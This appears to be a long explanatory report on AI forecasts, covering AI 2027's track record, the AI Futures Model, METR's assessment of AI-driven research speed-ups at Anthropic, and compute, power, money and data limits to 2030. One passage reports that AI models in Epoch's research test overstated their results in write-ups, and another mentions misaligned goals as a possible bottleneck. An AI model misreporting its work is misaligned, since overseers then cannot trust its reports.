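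The third was an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In METR's latest results, the 50% horizon is about one working week. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, it would be about 7 to 10 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach 120 hours in another 13 to 15 months.

That would be a large shortfall for a measure that was on schedule in February, but the scenario's curve steepens sharply. By March 2027, its AI can complete tasks that would take a skilled person years. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate can match such a curve at first and then fall far behind. The target also depends on the model used to set it. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, progress at the pace of *AI 2027* leads to a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, roughly 17 times as long as three weeks.

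Missing this target wouldn't rule out automating coding in 2027, because nobody knows how long a time horizon automation requires. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the ability needed after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The last figure, a 1.9-fold speed-up of algorithmic research, is close to the very uncertain estimate of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic in November.

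### Risks that arrived early

An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In spring 2026, it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. The other 22 were only starting to emerge or could not yet be tested. Predictions that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of the total but 87% of those with a clear result, so how accurate the scenario looks depends heavily on whether the other 22 are counted.

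The tracker also found that most predictions about capability were behind schedule, while several about security and government were ahead. A single figure for pace can't show this difference. The main example of an early development is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic attributed this to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and it limited access to about 40 organisations. In the scenario, the comparable step comes in January 2027, when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, a model only a little worse than the best human hackers.

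By that comparison, the risk arrived about nine months early. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline forecast, also compares Mythos with Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. Measured against Agent-1, it arrived a few months late. Mythos probably fits Agent-2 better, since Anthropic held it back and it was so good at hacking, but choosing the matching passage after the event can easily make a prediction look better or worse.

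Some of FutureSearch's other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the government has OpenBrain sideline employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon designating all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. Both involve a conflict over safety, but the events are very different. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details of a story were right, and notes that China had played a much smaller role than in the scenario. It moved its own forecast for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

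Strong hacking arrived earlier than the rescaled dates imply. At a pace of 0.65, a planner would expect Agent-2 around December 2027, 20 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Hacking can improve faster than other abilities because it draws on coding and, like coding, is often verifiable. A planner concerned about one risk should therefore track the abilities behind it rather than rely on the scenario's average pace.

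### Many plausible steps, one improbable story

Even if every step in *AI 2027* is plausible, the whole story is unlikely. Lifland told Filan that the specific goals the AI acquires had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. If so, the whole story is at most that likely. Vivid writing can hide this by making a story easier to imagine. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares some passages of *AI 2027* to a thriller.

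Choosing the most likely event at every step also tends to make a story too fast. A step expected to take three months can finish at most three months early but can run years late. Suppose each of four steps has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six, and a 20% chance of taking 12. Three months is the most likely duration for each, so a story built this way takes a year. But the average total is almost 23 months, and the chance of finishing within a year is only about 6%.

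The same approach makes a story too uneventful. If a major surprise has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen. But over the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027, it has a 62% chance of happening at least once. Lifland said the authors had tried to correct for this but probably hadn't included enough surprises.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. It called the scenario unrealistically smooth and predicted that it would look too fast in hindsight. That weakens the case for treating a pace of 0.65 as a failure, because a story made of the most likely steps should usually move faster than real events, even when it is written by people who understand the subject well.

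Kokotajlo accepts that his complete stories are unlikely to come true, and told Collier that he writes them alongside ordinary forecasts. Working through each step can show that an idea is more or less plausible than it first seemed. It also gives people something specific to disagree about, whereas phrases such as "fast take-off" can mean different things to different people. *AI 2027* invites its critics to write their own version from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

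Some critics have identified where they expect the scenario to go wrong. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* expected little disagreement with the scenario before 2027, apart from some doubt about the 1.5-fold speed-up in early 2026. This reader rejected the Agent-2 step, because by then AI research no longer needs people, even though they remain useful. Another critic wrote a competing forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, in which AI works much longer without supervision on simple, well-specified tasks, but there is broad agreement that language models are reaching a plateau. These objections are more useful than calling the whole scenario far-fetched, because readers can check them against events in 2027.

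But few critics accepted the invitation, and Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario. Without competing scenarios from the same time, it's hard to tell how impressive a pace of 0.65 is. A slower scenario might have predicted 2025 and 2026 more accurately, or it might have missed the growth in revenue.

The disputed step also remains largely untested. If supporters and critics both expected roughly the events of 2025 and 2026, those events have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change few minds about what comes next. Lifland thinks useful evidence will appear before AI research is fully automated, but that it will need careful interpretation. The most direct evidence would be how much a company's research slowed if its human researchers stopped contributing. In *AI 2027*, research would slow by half if they stopped in June 2027.

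## Whether AI speeds up AI research: the AI Futures Model and its updates

Critics of *AI 2027* dispute the step from AI that writes code to AI that directs research. The same step separates continued progress from accelerating progress. On the continued trajectory, companies add compute and researchers every year, and AI improves at a fairly steady rate. If AI also does a growing share of the research, each model helps to produce the next one sooner. But the remaining problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, so progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty does.

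The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, turned this contest into a quantitative model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It replaced the separate calculations behind the scenario with a single calculation that runs from the present to superintelligence. Some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are the forecasters' guesses, which anyone can change on a website.

### How the model works

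The model follows the leading AI company. Its main inputs are the company's compute, its human staff and the trend in METR's time horizon. It combines training compute and software efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, and estimates when there will be enough of it to reach each milestone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All of the company's coding, so that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI |
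| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

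The forecast date of the Automated Coder depended mostly on the time horizon. The forecasters extended the trend to the task length they thought full automation of coding would require, then adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff and for help from AI. They thought each doubling would be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's other settings held fixed, this assumption put the Automated Coder in 2029. A constant doubling time put it in 2034, or in 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently.

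Once AI writes all the code, the model turns to research taste, its term for research judgement. AI first replaces the researchers with the weakest judgement, so it adds little at the start and more as it improves. Research effort, R, is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute. In simplified form, software efficiency, S, then changes at this rate:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

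Dividing by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β, where β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose research effort has long been doubling every year, and AI suddenly doubles it once more. Software progress is at first twice as fast as before, but after a year it is only 33% faster, and after two years 14%, whatever the value of β. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to keep progress fast.

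The calculation behind *AI 2027* left this out. In it, a permanent twofold speed-up in research doubled the growth of software efficiency forever. Correcting that, and lowering the estimates of how much early AI helps, delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about two years. Counting the compute needed to run experiments delayed it by another year. Together with two smaller changes, these corrections moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031.

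Progress after the Automated Coder depends mainly on three parameters: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before, which makes a rapid take-off much more likely. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

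### From faster coding to faster progress

When coding gets faster, overall AI progress speeds up by much less, because coding is only one part of the work (Amdahl's law), experiments need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much of a speedup in researchers' work is lost before it reaches overall AI progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers who work L times faster make software progress √L times as fast. If software and training compute each account for half of overall progress, as in *AI 2027*, overall progress is (√L + 1)/2 times as fast.

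| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress initially requires speeding up labour roughly 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times after several months at the faster pace. A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does everything, including thinking and reading, ten times faster, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

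### Why the forecasters stopped relying on the time horizon alone

Two of the forecasters moved their medians for the Automated Coder earlier twice in 2026.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model with less help from early AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the time horizon |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

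These dates combine the model's output with judgement. In December, the model gave late 2030 with Lifland's settings, but he added more than a year to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model.

In April, AI Futures Project drew on the new version of METR's test and on results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Based on his impression of Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

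Since the required time horizon is a guess, and may not even be finite, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help:

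months to the Automated Coder = D × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, A is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo used 2, 20 and 5. The gain then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives other dates:

| Assumption | Automated Coder |
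|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three values | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder gives an uplift of 32, not 20 | September 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2, not 2 | May 2029 |
| Today's uplift is 4, not 2 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |

The uncertain end point matters much less than it did for the time horizon. Today's uplift matters more, and it is hard to measure.

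The revenue method extrapolates the relation between AI companies' revenue and their models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. In December, Kokotajlo had said that growth of at least fourfold in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates. But a company can also earn more by raising its margins or giving customers a larger share of its compute.

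All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's parameters, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, because he chose the parameters for each and the same model turned them into dates. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also still disagreed with one another, with Halstead's median at January 2029 and Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070.

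### What the measurements of uplift show

In METR's early 2025 trial, which the OECD also cited, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR randomly chose which of their tasks the developers could do with AI. The result is weak evidence about the coding agents that appeared later that year, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

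METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. In February, METR (2026) said this was probably too low. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought the true speed-up had grown since early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

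Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. The median answer was a speed-up of 1.25 in September 2025, and the geometric mean was 4 in April 2026. Cotra reports that informal estimates from staff using unreleased models had reached about 12 by November. The September survey covered heavy users of the company's coding tool, so differences in who answered may explain part of the rise. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

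Kokotajlo replies that a steady exaggeration wouldn't change the doubling time much. That holds only if the exaggeration is steady, and even a steady one would distort the level of uplift, to which the forecast is also sensitive. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and about the value of what they produced, because people can finish work faster without making it more valuable.

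Code output is another possible measure. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated that if coding was half of researchers' work, the simplest economic model gives an overall speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code is worth little without other work. Researchers would then spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in output would mean that AI had sped up the coding itself at least 23-fold.

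The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by 1.8 lowers Kwa's result to about 2.1, and if half of the remaining code is nearly useless, it falls to 1.5. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion that the speed-up was probably above 2. By the arithmetic above, even a speed-up of 2.1 to 2.8 would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's judgement in April that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress and helped mostly with engineering.

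### Whether AI can do the research itself

Tests of whole research projects also show a gap between engineering and judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research, then asked the original authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), team members recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the outcome harder to reinterpret afterwards. But two projects are a small sample, and authors may be hard on approaches that differ from their own.

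Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a standard that depends less on opinion. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

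AI does much better when it has a number to improve or an established procedure to follow. Vals AI gives models 24 hours and one high-end chip to compress a body of text as much as possible. Claude Fable 5.2 came within 0.6% of an established compression program's file size, whereas Fable 5.1 had been 9% behind. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions.

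Even research taste may improve quickly where a computer can check the answers. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on such tasks. Halstead also thought that poor reasoning habits and misaligned goals might become the bottleneck. In Epoch's test, for example, the models' write-ups overstated their results, and a company can't hand over its research to a system whose reports people have to check line by line.

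### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

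*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the baseline of 1 gives a speed-up of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If 1.4 is more accurate, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would not have surprised him much.

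Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Someone tracking only released models could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

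The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues shifted their attention from the Automated Coder to the later and more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress, and it draws on several methods:

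| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the original model, so the futures that remain are unusual, and their later course depends on the same equations that failed to predict the present. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI suggest a lower level, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be considerably better than the ones they tested. The date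 also moves later if the model must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November.

The straight-line method is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that AI's taste keeps improving as fast as it recently has, with no further acceleration. But it still relies on METR's estimate of the recent pace and on a guess about how much taste improves as benchmark scores rise. The other two methods rely on Anthropic's reports about itself, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it looks.

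### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

Cotra expects the speedup to compound, because each better model speeds up all of a company's researchers at once, and they then produce the next model sooner. Hiring more people is much slower. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lifland adds that a company with abundant AI labour could move into research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo doubts that AI must first learn continually, as people do, because companies could regularly retrain their models on the work of all their deployed agents.

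The main counter-argument is that each step takes more labour than the last. By the square-root rule, researchers have to work four times faster to double the speed of software progress. If they already work at nine times their original speed, they would have to reach 36 times, and overall progress would rise only from 2 to 3.5 times its original rate. Much of that gain would have to come from choosing better experiments, since faster coding helps little when the chips are already in use. Limits on total compute would make this even harder.

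The model's equation suggests how to tell the two apart. A one-off gain from AI would fade as ideas got harder to find, so Anthropic's pace would gradually slow towards its old rate during 2027. Even a constant speed-up of 1.7 would mean that AI's contribution was still growing, and a rising speed-up would support Cotra's view. This test requires someone to repeat METR's measurement with access to non-public models.

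## Whether inputs can keep growing to 2030: compute, power, money and data

AI has improved largely because companies have put exponentially more chips, electricity, money, data and researchers into it, and none of these can keep growing at recent rates for long. The October 2026 version of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, forecasts that this growth will reach its limits around 2030, so either AI will become very capable by about then or its progress will slow markedly.

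### The argument step by step

The essay starts from two sources of progress, more compute and better algorithms. It estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms triple what each unit of compute can achieve each year. Together they multiply "effective compute" by 12 a year. The essay predicts rapid growth until at least 2028, because companies are already building the data centres for it.

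After that, the limits come from chips, electricity, money and people. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto the most advanced chips. Even at full capacity, it might let world chip production grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, available compute grows by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). The essay forecasts that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly.

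The essay's growth rates roughly reproduce these durations. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it increases 144-fold in two years. If compute grows only 1.56-fold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, the same gain takes 3.2 years. It would take five to seven years if algorithmic improvement slowed to between 1.7-fold and 1.3-fold a year. That could happen, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms and companies can't expand their staff indefinitely. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000.

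A slowdown would also change when AGI is most likely to arrive. Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, companies complete slightly more than one tenfold increase a year. With slower chip growth they would complete about two-thirds of one, and the chance of AGI in any one year would fall by roughly 40%. If algorithms also improved more slowly, they would complete only 0.3 to 0.4 of one, and the chance would fall by roughly 60% to 70%. This supports the essay's view that the years to about 2030 are unusually important, but it doesn't show that AGI is likely in that period. AGI could need many more tenfold increases, or depend on something else, such as how much a system learns from each example.

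### How large training runs could get

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations would be feasible by 2030. Electricity would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected runs of 10^29 calculations, about 1,000 times as many as the leading models had used by then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives newer growth rates.

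| Input | Projection of September 2025 | Latest figure, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | Grows 4- to 5-fold a year | 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| Cost of training | Grows 2- to 3-fold a year, and the data centres for one run cost about $200 billion by 2030 | 3.5-fold a year |
| AI chips | Installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year | Capacity sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year |
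| Power for the largest run | Grows 2.1-fold a year, to about 10 gigawatts by 2030 | The largest data centres approach 1 gigawatt |

The fivefold average may overstate recent growth in training compute. The largest run with a public estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which took about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations according to Our World in Data. The previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, came out in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate. The record therefore almost doubled in 14 months, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by more than six. The comparison is rough because about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute estimate, and many of those are among the newest and most capable. None of the seven models with the largest estimates is from Anthropic, for example.

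The 2030 projection can absorb some slowing. From Astra's level, threefold growth would reach 10^29 by the end of 2030.

Completing a run of 10^29 calculations in two months would still take the equivalent of about 64 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 calculations a second, and a large training run uses perhaps 30% of that capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the run would occupy about a tenth of it at the end of 2029, compared with about 2.5% for a leading run in 2025.

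Training for longer would reduce the number of chips needed, but companies have less to gain from it than before. A run that takes too long may produce a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI found that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

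### Chips and memory

For a while, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share were 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would have 80% in just under five years. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three. After that, their compute couldn't grow much faster than the world's.

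The world's total AI computing capacity has been more than tripling each year, as Newman reported, but new supply has grown more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Shipments of Google's own chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

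Factory capacity is the next limit. AI chips take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading ones, so their share can double only once more.

Memory may run short sooner. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity. It forecasts that in 2026 the average smartphone price will rise about 29% and shipments of both phones and PCs will fall about 14% (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). This suggests that AI companies are outbidding other buyers, who bear most of the shortage for now. Those buyers can't keep absorbing it once most of the supply goes to AI.

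Rising rents for chips already in use are the best early sign that chips are the limiting input. Rents rise when companies want more compute than factories can supply, and fall when companies run out of money or customers. By May 2026, rents had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to process them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Companies also began rationing compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

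By this measure, chips were already a binding constraint in 2026, though AI companies kept getting more of them. A slowdown in chip sales would also take time to show up in the total stock. Suppose sales and the stock have both been growing 2.5-fold a year, and sales growth then drops to 1.56-fold. If no chips are retired, the stock still grows 1.9-fold the next year and 1.75-fold the year after.

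### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that electricity would be the first constraint, but by 2025 it saw several ways around the problem. Companies can train one model across several sites, build gas plants off the grid, or combine solar panels with batteries. 80,000 Hours reckons that they could also afford to pay two or three times as much for power, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI.

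The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest site would then have grown about 2.2-fold a year, much slower than the trend in training compute, so the largest runs will increasingly need several sites or a bigger share of one. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity for the end of 2028 has to be under construction by the end of 2026, which gives observers some warning.

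National power supply is a more distant problem. At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would raise that to 40%. The country would then need many new power stations, which regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay.

If power became the tightest limit, chips would sit idle after delivery, so longer delays before they enter service would be a sign of it. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said installation took about three months. By late that year, it said chips were installed "within weeks". One company can't represent the industry, but these figures don't suggest that power had become the main obstacle.

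### Money and debt

80,000 Hours argues that AI could pay for its own growth. The leading companies' revenue was running at about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. If it tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years, a level the essay associates with AI that can do most remote work. This premise is partly circular, because revenue can grow that much only if AI becomes far more useful, which requires compute that the revenue has to pay for. If AI stayed weak at long, ill-defined work, revenue would level off once businesses had automated the checkable tasks, and investment would fall.

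*Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that assistants that can't work alone could hardly earn more than about $100 billion a year from programmers and lawyers, or $20,000 from each of five million professionals. Revenue growth should therefore fade between 2026 and 2028 unless AI improves. Total revenue has reached $100 billion without levelling off, though some of it comes from customers outside those professions. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but even the slower rate would multiply its revenue by 4.7 in a year.

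Capital spending by the largest technology companies reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and is projected to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so they increasingly borrow. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread. According to Fortune, Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, roughly 13 times its annualised revenue.

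Debt could make a slowdown more abrupt. A company that pays for construction from its profits can cut back gradually, but one that borrows has to repay even if revenue is lower than expected, and lenders can all lose confidence at once.

The cost of compute looks like the hardest limit to avoid around 2030. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep increasing their use fourfold a year only if total supply grows as fast. Chips' performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so spending on new capacity would have to grow 4/1.49 ≈ 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

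The first signs that a lack of money was limiting AI's growth would be higher interest rates for AI borrowers, postponed data centres and falling chip rental prices. In 2026, both borrowing and chip rental prices were rising, which suggests that chips were scarce rather than money.

### Why reasoning training could not keep its early pace

One source of rapid growth has already reached its limit. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* examined the compute that developers use for reasoning training, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as it had for o1, released four months earlier. Total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year, and a part can't outgrow the whole for long. If the total is G times as large as the part, and the part grows r-fold a year, the two meet after this many years:

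t = ln G / ln(r / 4)

Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold a year. At that rate, reasoning training would close a 1,000-fold gap with the largest training runs in 15 months, allowing for growth in those runs too. At tenfold a year, it would have taken seven and a half years. The actual gap was probably smaller. Epoch estimated that reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, used 6 × 10^23 calculations, when the largest training runs used more than 10^26. At the faster rate, that gap of about 170-fold closes in 11 months, and Epoch expected the two to meet by 2026. By October 2026, reinforcement learning made up most of training compute, according to 80,000 Hours.

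This makes further gains from reinforcement learning much slower. Ord calculated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. That increase would take 16 months at the pace from o1 to o3, but more than six and a half years at fourfold growth a year. Ord therefore expects most future gains to come from longer reasoning, which makes each answer more expensive and adds to the demand for chips. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, for example, took more than 100 billion output tokens.

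By November 2026, this limit had not visibly slowed the growth of METR's time horizon. Better training problems and algorithms may have contributed more to that growth than added compute did. Companies may also have returned to larger text-prediction runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the earlier pause in those runs to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models, both of which could be temporary.

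### The supply of human text

Epoch AI estimates that people have published between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of text, and that language models' training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in mid-2024, has 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and took about 4 × 10^25 calculations to train. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. If datasets kept growing 2.7-fold a year from that size, they would reach the low estimate of all published text in spring 2026 and the high estimate in late 2028.

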